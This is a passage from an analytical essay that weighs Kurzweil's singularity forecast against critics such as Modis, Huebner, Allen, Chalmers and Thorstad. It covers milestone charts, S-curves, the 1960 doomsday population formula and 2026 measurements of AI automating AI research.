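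Kurzweil gives a general reason to expect new technologies to keep replacing old ones. Rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they run short of food, but he thinks the two resources that feed an evolutionary process are "relatively unbounded". The first is the growing order of the process itself, as when engineers use computers to design better computers. The second is the variety of its surroundings, which for technology includes human ingenuity and changing markets.

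Markets can also end improvement, because people stop paying for more of something once they have enough. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant who became one of Kurzweil's most persistent critics, points out in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) that there is no longer any demand for faster cars or thinner pocket calculators. He expects demand for computing power to run out in the same way, far below the levels Kurzweil forecasts. He gives no evidence of when that would happen, and people have found many more uses for extra computing power than for faster cars.

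Kurzweil says the law applies to all technology, but his measurements come mostly from information technology. He cites computer memory, the number of machines on the internet, and wireless communication, whose power he said was doubling every ten or eleven months. He also recalls that critics of the Human Genome Project calculated that it would take thousands of years at the speed of the early equipment, but it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. The project is a fair example of the mistake people make when they ignore exponential growth, but its success does not show that transport, housing or energy follow the same law.

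Kurzweil claims that the rate of progress in technology as a whole doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. It is unclear what he is counting. Computing speed can be measured in instructions per second, but nobody has defined a year's worth of progress so that two people measuring it separately would get the same answer.

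In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* (Bess), the historian Michael Bess takes such statements literally to see where they lead. He starts from Kurzweil's claim that the twentieth century's achievements equal twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000, and that progress will double in the next fourteen years and again in the seven after that. If the intervals keep halving, they add up to 28 years, and progress becomes infinite in 2028. Kurzweil would reject that conclusion, since his 2001 essay says growth rates remain finite. But then the halving has to stop at some point, and the law does not determine when.

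### How the milestone chart was made

Kurzweil extends the law beyond computing using a chart of milestones in the history of life and technology. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a tenfold increase. The milestones fall roughly on a straight line that slopes down towards the present, with billions of years between the early ones and decades between the latest.

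Modis had collected the data for his own research. He started with timelines of the most important events in history from different authors and fields, which together listed 302 milestones. He grouped the dates into clusters and averaged each one to get 28 "canonical" milestones. The earliest is the Big Bang, and the latest, dated to 1995, combines the internet with the sequencing of the human genome.

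Modis is frank about the weaknesses in his data. By one of his counts, only twelve of his fifteen timelines were independent, though he gives thirteen elsewhere. One list came without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted for his class. Only the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar" covered the whole period with dates. Averaging also made some dates wrong. For example, Modis's date for an asteroid collision, 55 million years ago, is too recent because he averaged it with later events.

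The choice of events is a bigger problem than the dates. After the first animals, the list moves on to mammals, primates, the split between humans and chimpanzees, stone tools and agriculture, following only the line of descent that led to humans. Modis acknowledges that he largely ignored how change has proceeded elsewhere in the universe. The list also largely omits other life on Earth, where most species are not evolving toward technology.

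People also remember recent events in finer detail. Modis raised this objection to his own data after someone told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone would remember Facebook in a thousand years. He concluded that fading memory alone could explain the whole exponential pattern.

A historian might pick events 1,600, 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years before the day of writing because the recent past seems more eventful. Each interval between events is half the one before, so history appears to accelerate towards the present. A historian who worked the same way in 1500 would have found that history was accelerating towards 1500. Modis's 28 milestones nearly follow this pattern, since on average each one lies a little less than half as far from the year 2000 as the one before.

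Combining lists from many authors removes individual quirks but not a bias they all share. Still, better memory of recent events cannot account for all of the acceleration. The price of computing doesn't depend on what historians find memorable, and hardly anyone doubts that technology changed daily life more between 1800 and 2000 than between 800 and 1000. The chart exaggerates the acceleration by an unknown amount, so it is a poor measure of the rate.

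Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argues that the singularity will always seem about to happen and never come. His Technium essay, *The Singularity Is Always Near*, cites an extension of Kurzweil's chart by the blogger Kevin Drum. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) calls the extension "utterly invalid" because nobody can extend a straight line into the future when time is on a logarithmic axis. He writes that the chart's only point is that there has been acceleration. This is a sensible limit, and it means that the chart does not support 2045 or any other date.

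### When the curve levels off

Modis's main objection is that exponential growth never lasts. *There Will Be No Singularity* (Modis, 2011) claims that every exponential curve of a real growth process is part of an S-curve.

He also tries to estimate how near the ceiling is. He calculates that once growth has reached about 13% of its ceiling, an S-curve and the matching exponential differ by 15%, which he considers a clear difference. So a process that still looks exponential is below 13%. But he thinks a process cannot seriously affect society before it reaches about 10% of its ceiling, just as a seedling below a tenth of a tree's final height is easily trampled. He concludes that a trend which looks exponential and is already changing the world has only about a sevenfold to fourteenfold increase left.

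The calculation is right, but the conclusion depends on the rule about seedlings. A technology could change society at a millionth of its eventual ceiling, and nobody could tell in advance. In the book that Eden and colleagues edited, Kurzweil answers that Modis confuses individual technologies with the trend that runs across them. He says the physics of computation leaves room for trillions of times more improvement, similar to the improvement since computing began. According to Modis, Kurzweil accepts in his 2005 book that his exponentials will eventually turn into S-curves, but expects this only after the singularity.

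They therefore agree that growth will level off but disagree about when. Kurzweil's limit is physical, and progress could stop far below it if further improvement cost more than people would pay. Jonathan Huebner gives the example of a canal across the United States from the Atlantic to the Pacific, which is physically possible but makes no economic sense.

Modis also answers the claim that new technologies keep taking over. A series of small S-curves can itself form a large one, and he gives the discovery of the chemical elements and the spread of Italian railways as examples. In his scheme, the small curves last longest in the middle of the large one and get shorter as it nears its ceiling. He applied this to Microsoft's Windows. Windows XP had lasted longest and its two successors a little over half as long, so he estimated that the technology was between 69% and 80% exhausted.

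Kurzweil interprets ever shorter intervals as acceleration, while Modis, in his scheme for Windows, interprets them as a sign of exhaustion. But the curve Modis fits to his cosmic milestones has the opposite pattern, with intervals that are shortest at the midpoint and grow longer afterwards. Short intervals alone are therefore not enough to determine a position on a curve.

For the milestones, Modis assumes that each one is equally important and defines importance as the amount of change multiplied by the time until the next milestone. Shorter gaps then mean more change. He fits both an exponential and a logistic pattern to the result and gets very different forecasts:

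| Milestone after 1995 | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

In the exponential version, a new milestone arrives every six days by 2022, and change becomes infinite less than a year later. This happens because change grows exponentially with each milestone rather than each year, so the gaps between milestones shrink by a constant factor, as doubling times do in hyperbolic growth.

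The logistic pattern fits the past slightly better, but Modis calls this a weak argument and puts more weight on the forecasts. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he observes that the exponential milestones for 2008, 2015 and 2018 have not appeared. He suggests that the milestone due around 2033 could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

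The missing milestones are weaker evidence against the exponential fit than they seem. Modis identified the earlier milestones by averaging dates from many retrospective lists, and no such lists exist yet for the 2010s. A future list might well include an AI milestone from that decade. The logistic fit also leads Modis to the strange conclusion that the universe will end in roughly another 15 billion years, because the curve is symmetrical around the 1990s. Twenty-eight milestones, mostly from human history, cannot support that conclusion.

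His method has failed on a much simpler question. In 2005 he forecast that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population and that use in the European Union would not rise much above 67%. Elsewhere it would grow from 18% to a ceiling of 33% within ten years. He expected another wave of growth eventually, but not for about a decade. Growth did not stop at these ceilings. By the early 2020s more than nine in ten Americans were online, as were about two-thirds of all people.

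Modis's two curves for world population have a similar problem. The S-curve fitted to data from 1900 to 2009 is already flattening, while the one fitted to data from the year 0 to 2000 climbs to 1,750 billion people by 2700. Modis reports an uncertainty of up to 75% for the larger figure and doesn't treat it as a serious forecast. Still, the same type of curve produces population ceilings that differ by a factor of more than a hundred depending on the years in the sample, so finding the level at which growth stops is much harder than showing that it must stop.

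### Innovations per head

If each generation of technology gives people better tools for inventing the next, the average person should become more inventive. Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, tested this with a published list of 8,583 important events in the history of science and technology. For the 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages, he divided the number per year by world population. The resulting rate rose until the nineteenth century and then fell, and his fitted curve peaks in 1873.

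Huebner interprets this as a sign that technology is approaching an economic limit. He calculated that it had reached 85% of the limit by 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. These percentages follow from his choice of curve, a version of the bell curve, which encloses a finite area. Any curve that falls back to zero fast enough has most of its area behind us once we are well past the peak.

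Huebner accepts that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth. But world population grew by a factor of 3.77 during the century, so the number of innovations could have doubled while the number per head fell by almost half. His curve of innovations per head falls in 2024 to three per year per billion people, the highest rate of the Dark Ages. In a world of eight billion people, that rate gives about 24 innovations a year, compared with about one a year in the Dark Ages, when the population was a few hundred million.

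Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, objects that the people who produce innovations are a declining share of the world's population. If most population growth happens in countries with few laboratories, innovations per person fall even when every inventor is as productive as before. Huebner had tried to address this by also counting US patents per US resident, which peaked in 1916. According to Reason's *Creative Accounting*, that rate had halved by 1985 but recovered to 75% of its peak by 1999.

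The list includes 37 separate events involving space shuttle missions, which Huebner thinks makes recent decades look more inventive than they were. But an editor in 2004 could not know which discoveries of the 1990s would turn out to matter, and this would make recent decades look less inventive. A later count, *Inventive processes in nature*, takes its early figures from a timeline of inventions and its last two from patent applications, assuming that 2% of them find any real use. If the true share were 4%, those two figures would be twice as high.

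Huebner's data are consistent with Kurzweil's conclusion, since total progress could accelerate while progress per person declined. But they cast some doubt on the premise that better tools make each inventor more productive. If each innovation takes more and more people to produce, the pace of progress depends on how many people do research, unless machines start doing a large share of it. Huebner lists artificial intelligence among the inventions that might reverse the decline.

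### The population formula for 13 November 2026

Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist, and Andrey Korotayev, a Russian anthropologist, calculated dates by fitting hyperbolic curves to lists of milestones. On these curves, the rate of change becomes infinite around 2027 to 2029. Korotayev interprets the date as a turning point after which change slows down, and does not expect anything to become infinite.

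The most recent milestones determine these dates. The billions of years before them contribute almost nothing, because a decade makes no visible difference to an interval of a billion years. In Modis's list, the gaps between milestones shrink by a factor of about 2.1 each time. Applying that factor to the milestones of 1900 and 1950 gives a T of about 1995, while applying it to those of 1950 and 1995 gives about 2036.

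The oldest well-known forecast of this type is about to reach its date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population over nearly two thousand years. They suggested that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population might be better at keeping itself alive and growing. Percentage growth would then rise with population, which makes the curve hyperbolic. The formula that fitted best was

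N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The population becomes infinite at t = 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026. They gave a margin of error of about five and a half years.

The formula gives these values, next to the approximate real ones:

| Date | Formula | Real population | Formula divided by real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 0.9 |
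| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 1.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 3.4 |
| 7 October 2026 | about 1,700 billion | 8.3 billion | about 200 |

The forecast was remarkably accurate for more than thirty years. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway between publication and doomsday, the real population was slightly ahead of the formula. But by 2000 the formula was 12% too high, and by 2020 it gave more than three times the real population.

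The pattern of population growth had changed much earlier. According to the census figures that Huebner used, percentage growth in world population peaked in 1963, three years after the paper appeared, and then declined. Under the formula, it would have kept rising, to 3.7% a year by 2000. The total stayed close to the curve for decades because growth in 1963 was faster than the formula predicted and took a long time to fall behind. A check of the total alone in 1990 would have shown an excellent fit, even though the law had stopped describing population growth a generation earlier.

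*End of the world in 2026?*, an online explanation of the model, says the model failed because it left out finite resources. The missing factor seems more likely to have been choice. Faktoje (2024), an Albanian fact-checking outlet, attributes the slowdown in population growth mainly to falling birth rates, and Modis thinks richer people preferred other things to having more children. Von Foerster and his colleagues had assumed that technology would keep feeding a growing population, and their model failed even though mass starvation did not end the growth.

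Von Foerster probably did not take the date literally. In 1960, Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that he did not really believe the population would become infinite, and his paper ends with a call for birth control. On that reading, the paper was a warning about what would happen if nothing changed, and he and his co-authors wanted growth to slow.

The paper also claimed that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These margins shrink only because later observers would have had better data for fitting the same curve. If the curve is wrong, the estimates converge on a date when nothing happens. The margin of error likewise covers errors in the data but not the possibility that growth will stop following the formula. *End of the world in 2026?* also notes that changing the exponent to 1.17 gives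 a reasonably good fit with a doomsday around 2100.

A fitted curve must stop matching the data by the date on which it becomes infinite, but the mathematics does not show whether a catastrophe, a breakthrough or a gradual decline in the birth rate will break the pattern first. This applies directly to hyperbolic fits such as Panov's and Korotayev's. It does not refute the 2045 prediction, because Kurzweil's curve never becomes infinite. But his prediction also needs a growth rate that keeps rising for decades, and population's growth rate stopped rising.

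### Trends and laws

The philosopher Karl Popper used population growth to make a similar point three years before von Foerster's paper. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he distinguished between laws of nature, which hold wherever their conditions are met, and trends, which are historical facts about what increased or decreased in a particular place over a particular period. Popper accepted that trends exist and can be explained, but he argued that they persist only as long as the conditions behind them do. He wrote that a trend in population growth that had lasted for thousands of years might change within a decade.

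Karl Popper thought that people who claim to have found laws of historical development usually mistake a trend for a law. They forget that the trend depends on certain conditions, or cannot imagine those conditions changing. The law of accelerating returns is open to this criticism. Kurzweil argues that every invention results from human drama and competition, and finds it remarkable that such chaotic processes produce such smooth curves. Smoothness does suggest that a trend does not depend on any one inventor or company, but a change that affects everyone could still disrupt it. The world's population also grew smoothly while hundreds of millions of couples made separate decisions.

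On Popper's view, the law is a trend that depends on at least four conditions. Returns to research must not diminish too quickly, people must keep paying for more, a new technology must be ready when the old one stops improving, and physical limits must still be far away. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil writes that we can "confidently predict" continued growth in computing once we see it as an instance of the general law. But he accepts a version of Popper's view in his 2006 reply to Kelly, where he says that before extending even a valid exponential chart, one has to make sure that the technologies needed to sustain it are available and will not level off. Anyone extending the curve to 2045 therefore has to examine the particular technologies that are supposed to sustain it, as Kurzweil tries to do at length in his book.

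## The step from computing power to superhuman intelligence

A computer with the capacity of a billion brains cannot think without the right software. Kurzweil accepts this in a passage of his 2005 book that AI Impacts quotes, where he calls computing capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and the software of intelligence "even more critical". His forecast therefore also depends on the software being ready when the hardware is.

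### Copying the brain

In 2005, Kurzweil expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. Neuroscientists would scan it in ever finer detail, work out what each region computes, and write programs that compute the same thing. He argued that this work was speeding up as fast as computing. The resolution of scanning tools was doubling every year, and databases of brain scans and models were doubling in size about as often. Because researchers quickly turned new data into working models, he expected the models to improve just as fast and to be good enough for human-level AI by the end of the 2020s.

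The amount of data is much easier to measure than understanding, and a database of scans can double in size without neuroscientists understanding any better what the scans show. Kurzweil also defines no endpoint for the software part of his forecast. He named a year for the hardware by estimating how many calculations a brain performs. AI Impacts notes that he argues software progress is fast but never measures it in years or compares it with hardware progress, so it is unclear whether the necessary hardware and software would arrive together.

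### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who had also founded a brain research institute, and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's second assumption in "The Singularity Isn't Near", published in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software and that there are three ways to get it: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves did not expect any of these to succeed by 2045.

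Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. The closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons, so the brain gets harder to understand as they learn more about it. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes this passage as their answer to the law of accelerating returns. If they are right, doubling the data may less than double understanding, and Kurzweil's curve for neuroscience will flatten. They suppose that a singularity might occur some day but expect it to be "a very long time coming", in a passage that *Existential risk from AI* reproduces.

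In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read the book he was criticising, since he cited only the 2001 essay. Kurzweil's main argument was that the genome, which contains the brain's design, is too small to specify trillions of unique connections. He concluded that the brain must repeat the same patterns, so a scientist who understands one copy understands the rest. He put the genome at about 800 million bytes, which he thought would compress to about 50 million, with about half of that describing the brain. He also denied that software lags behind hardware. His example was a production-planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

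The genome argument shows that the brain's initial design is far simpler than a full wiring diagram. But a short set of instructions can be very hard to understand, and an adult brain also contains decades of learning that the genome does not specify. The planning example is weak for a different reason, because programmers in 1988 already had a method that solved the problem slowly, whereas nobody in 2011 had a slow program for general intelligence that only needed speeding up.

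Cannon (2011) objected more directly in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that understanding may not be necessary, because scanning lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand. He had brain simulation in mind, but his general point has turned out to be right about a different technology.

### Training instead of copying

The AI systems of the 2020s come from the third route, building something from scratch. A large language model is a network of simple units, loosely inspired by neurons, with billions of adjustable connections. During training, a computer adjusts these connections in tiny steps to make the network better at predicting text. Developers then train it further on tasks where they can score the answers. They don't need a map of the brain, and they still understand only a little of how the finished network works.

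Engineers have advanced AI without first understanding the brain, which weakens Allen and Greaves's argument that the brain's complexity would slow progress. Kurzweil's conclusion has held up better, but he expected progress to come from scanning and reverse engineering the brain, which contributed little to current systems. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, he will have been right about the date even though he was mostly wrong about how it would be achieved.

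More generally, he was right that more computing power can produce better software, as it does with trained networks. Allen and Greaves had treated software as a separate problem that faster machines would not solve. Algorithms have also improved measurably. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a factor of about two and a half each year, faster than the yearly doubling Kurzweil claimed for hardware.

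The computing power that developers use to train a model has grown even faster, by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. On Kurzweil's figures, cheaper computing would account for only a doubling each year, so much of the rest must have come from larger budgets, which the law of accelerating returns does not guarantee. Cunningham and colleagues write that one of the main reasons to expect a slowdown is that economic growth may be too slow to support continued investment.

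In Kurzweil's version of the singularity, people also merge with machines. Connecting a brain to the cloud still requires detailed knowledge of the brain, which language models do not provide. The complexity brake may therefore apply to the merger even though it did not stop AI.

### Chalmers's three premises

Human-level AI would still be far short of the superintelligence that singularity writers predict. The usual bridge between them is Good's argument that intelligent machines will design better ones. The philosopher David Chalmers rewrote it as a series of premises so that opponents would have to say which one they reject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses three labels. AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

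1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Every step includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to create them.

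Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. He judges intelligence by behaviour alone, so he can set aside whether such a machine would be conscious. To reject the premise, a critic would then have to claim that something in the brain is not mechanical, and Chalmers thinks there is little evidence for that.

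The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if small improvements to it produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction reliably creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve it so that it creates geniuses. Brain simulation has the same problem, because beyond a certain point, improving the simulation makes the copy more accurate without making it more intelligent. A learning algorithm can be improved and then trained for longer. The switch from simulating brains to training networks therefore makes the premise more plausible than it was on Kurzweil's original route.

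The third premise requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. If each gain is instead half the previous one (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Both sequences begin with the same step, so it is impossible to tell from the first improvement, however impressive, which of them is under way.

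Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He still finds the thesis plausible, and points out that a fairly small difference in design ability seems to explain why Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person designs nothing of importance.

Because it is hard to say what "10% more intelligent" means, Chalmers offers a version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligent". It needs only some ability that helps its owner create systems with more of that ability. Programming is an obvious candidate. This version does not show that other abilities would grow with it, and Chalmers accepts that an explosion in programming skill might do little for the ability to solve social problems.

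Some versions of the argument add an explosion in speed. If machines need two years of work to double their own speed, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in hyperbolic growth, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers says that physics rules out infinite speed. The doubling times would also stop halving well before any physical limit on speed if some part of each cycle takes a fixed time. With even one week of manufacturing or training per cycle, infinitely many cycles take infinitely long. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) concludes more generally that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the time for each cycle rapidly approaches zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity.

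Chalmers's argument does not imply a date of 2045. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades. He accepted the argument in outline but doubted Kurzweil's timetable, writing in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years. His conclusion also depends on what people do, since he thought the most likely obstacles were that people or machines might choose not to build the next system or might stop others from building it.

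### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) he objects to the claim that an intelligence explosion would follow. Defenders of that claim expect machines to surpass people by several orders of magnitude, which requires very fast growth to continue through a long series of improvements. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim for which nobody has provided correspondingly strong evidence.

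He is right that the Turing example is weak. It is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also conflates intelligence with the ability to design computers. Some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed one.

Thorstad's main evidence comes from the economics of research. He compares looking for ideas to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish get caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

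The best-known study of this pattern is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. It measures research productivity by dividing a field's rate of progress by the research effort behind it. Thorstad reports that, for computer chips, this measure fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because the industry kept putting far more people and money into research. Like Huebner's counts of innovations, this casts doubt on the premise that better tools make each researcher more productive.

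Thorstad adds that one slow step can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of a program's work becomes instantaneous and the last tenth cannot be sped up, the program runs at most ten times faster. Self-improving AI would need chips, factories and electricity as well as ideas, and it is hard to see how all of these could become thousands of times faster at once. Transistors also can't shrink much further, because their smallest features are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

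His last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, which found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. But for chess and Go, this result depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic: a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten times as much, whether the two are beginners or grandmasters. A program that gains 100 points a year therefore multiplies its odds against any fixed opponent by the same factor every year, which is exponential growth. Chalmers had warned that an argument for explosive growth can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on its logarithm. Chess ratings also don't measure whether better machines are proportionately better at designing machines.

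### Why diminishing returns may not prevent an explosion

The research on chips is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it first appears. Research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, but the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty-one times in the same period. On average, each doubling therefore required only about 14% more research effort than the one before.

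The industry had to hire more researchers because human researchers do not become 14% more numerous or productive each time chips improve. AI researchers would run on the chips, so if doubling the chips' power doubled the number of AI researchers, research effort would grow much faster than the difficulty of the problem, and progress would accelerate despite the diminishing returns. This calculation covers only the search for ideas, not how fast anyone could build the factories, so Thorstad's point about bottlenecks still applies.

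Thorstad anticipates part of this reply. He argues that easy discoveries run out because of the problem itself, so replacing human researchers with artificial ones will not prevent it. He is right, but the rate of discovery also depends on how many researchers are working. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the question as a contest between diminishing returns and self-improvement. On this view, the disagreement is about the size of the two effects, so showing that one of them exists does not settle it.

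### Fast computing in a slower economy

Even an explosion in AI research might not speed up progress in many other areas. The Australian economist John Quiggin raised this problem in a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, and he republished the review in October 2026. He wrote that computing had improved very quickly while progress in most other areas was slow.

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an economic singularity, a point after which cheap computing makes the whole economy grow faster and faster. Whether this can happen depends on how easily computing can replace everything else. If it can do so easily, people will spend a growing share of their money on computing as its price falls, and the fast-growing part of the economy will come to dominate. Otherwise, the share they spend on it will shrink, and the slow-growing parts will hold back the rest. Nordhaus tested for the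 first pattern in US economic data, for example by checking whether a rising share of income was going to the owners of capital. He concluded that a singularity was not near.

His data predate large language models, and such tests can detect a change only after it has begun. Thorstad treats an economic singularity as a separate claim, weaker than that of an intelligence explosion, and thinks it deserves serious consideration.

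More recent evidence shows a similar gap. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. They may be poor judges of a fast-moving technology, but their answers show that AI's effect on ordinary business lags far behind its test scores.

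Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by separating narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI might improve very quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, and much more slowly at everything else. Chalmers raises the same idea when he questions whether other abilities would keep up with programming.

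### AI research by AI in 2026

When Chalmers and Allen wrote about the intelligence explosion, they were discussing machines that did not exist. AI companies now use their models to develop the next ones, so parts of the process can be measured.

Much of the evidence appears in a September 2026 paper by 22 researchers, including Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises the paper, and Dong Jing's (董静) *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* describes its calculations. The table combines figures from both articles with others from Cunningham and colleagues. All but the last come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

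| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic |
| Approved code that AI writes | Low single digits in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About eight times as many in mid-2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Research decisions in which Claude does better than a human researcher | 50% for models of 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |
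| Productivity gain from AI, by staff's own estimate | About fourfold | Anthropic |
| Productivity gain from AI, by technical workers' own estimate | 1.4-fold to twofold | METR |

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

These numbers measure different things, and none measures the speed of AI progress. Lines of code are a particularly poor measure, because good research often needs little code and AI makes long programs easy to produce. The 26% is a share of the work, as rated by Anthropic's own models. If AI did this share instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the time, making research about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, AI would have to take over half the work. AI also helps people with the tasks they still lead, so the real effect could be larger. But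 Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress, and this simple calculation suggests that finding is consistent with the steep rise to 26%.

People also still do some of the most important work. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that people choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. If these tasks are hard to automate, they correspond to the slow tenth in Thorstad's example.

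Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate whether the loop is strong enough to accelerate without any further growth in staff or computing power. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. In simplified form, their condition is

r × u × 6.5 > 1.

Here r is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The second factor, u, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. The last number is how many points a model gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. The left side must exceed 1 for each improvement to lead to a larger one.

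Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. A self-sustaining acceleration then requires u to be at least 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive. The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8, and if productivity rose fourfold over that period, each point added about 9%. Reaching the threshold would have required about an elevenfold rise, and Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold estimate very likely too high.

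They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but is getting stronger. This depends heavily on r, which they estimate from incomplete data. Their estimates put the left side of the condition at about 0.56. According to Dong, the paper by Hinton and his co-authors uses estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9, based on the history of three areas of AI research. With the other numbers unchanged, those values would put the left side between about 0.7 and 1.1, so at the top of the range the acceleration would already have begun. But if AI has only doubled productivity, as the higher figure in METR's survey suggests, the left side stays near 0.5 even when r is 1.9. Nobody outside the companies has the data to narrow this down, and the companies may not have measured it well.

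Hinton and his co-authors focus mainly on what would happen if AI did all of the research. They estimate that one leading company's computers could then run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the few thousand people who work on the most advanced models today. More efficient algorithms would let the same computers run more of these researchers, so whether progress accelerates would depend only on r. If r stays above 1, they calculate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

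On that projection, Kurzweil's date could easily be too late. But r comes from a period when people did the research, and the projection needs it to hold while AI improves far beyond anything in the data. The authors, who signed in a personal capacity, do not claim that this will happen. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, lists the obstacles they recognise: limits on hardware, tasks that are hard to automate, and diminishing returns to research. These resemble Thorstad's objections, but the authors think the feedback could overcome them.

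The limit on hardware may matter most. AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and many ideas only help in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones. As an extreme illustration, they describe a case in which better algorithms stop helping once they get ahead of the available computing power, and progress stalls until someone builds more. An intelligence explosion would then have to wait for chips, power stations and data centres. Local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

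## How singularity forecasts have fared

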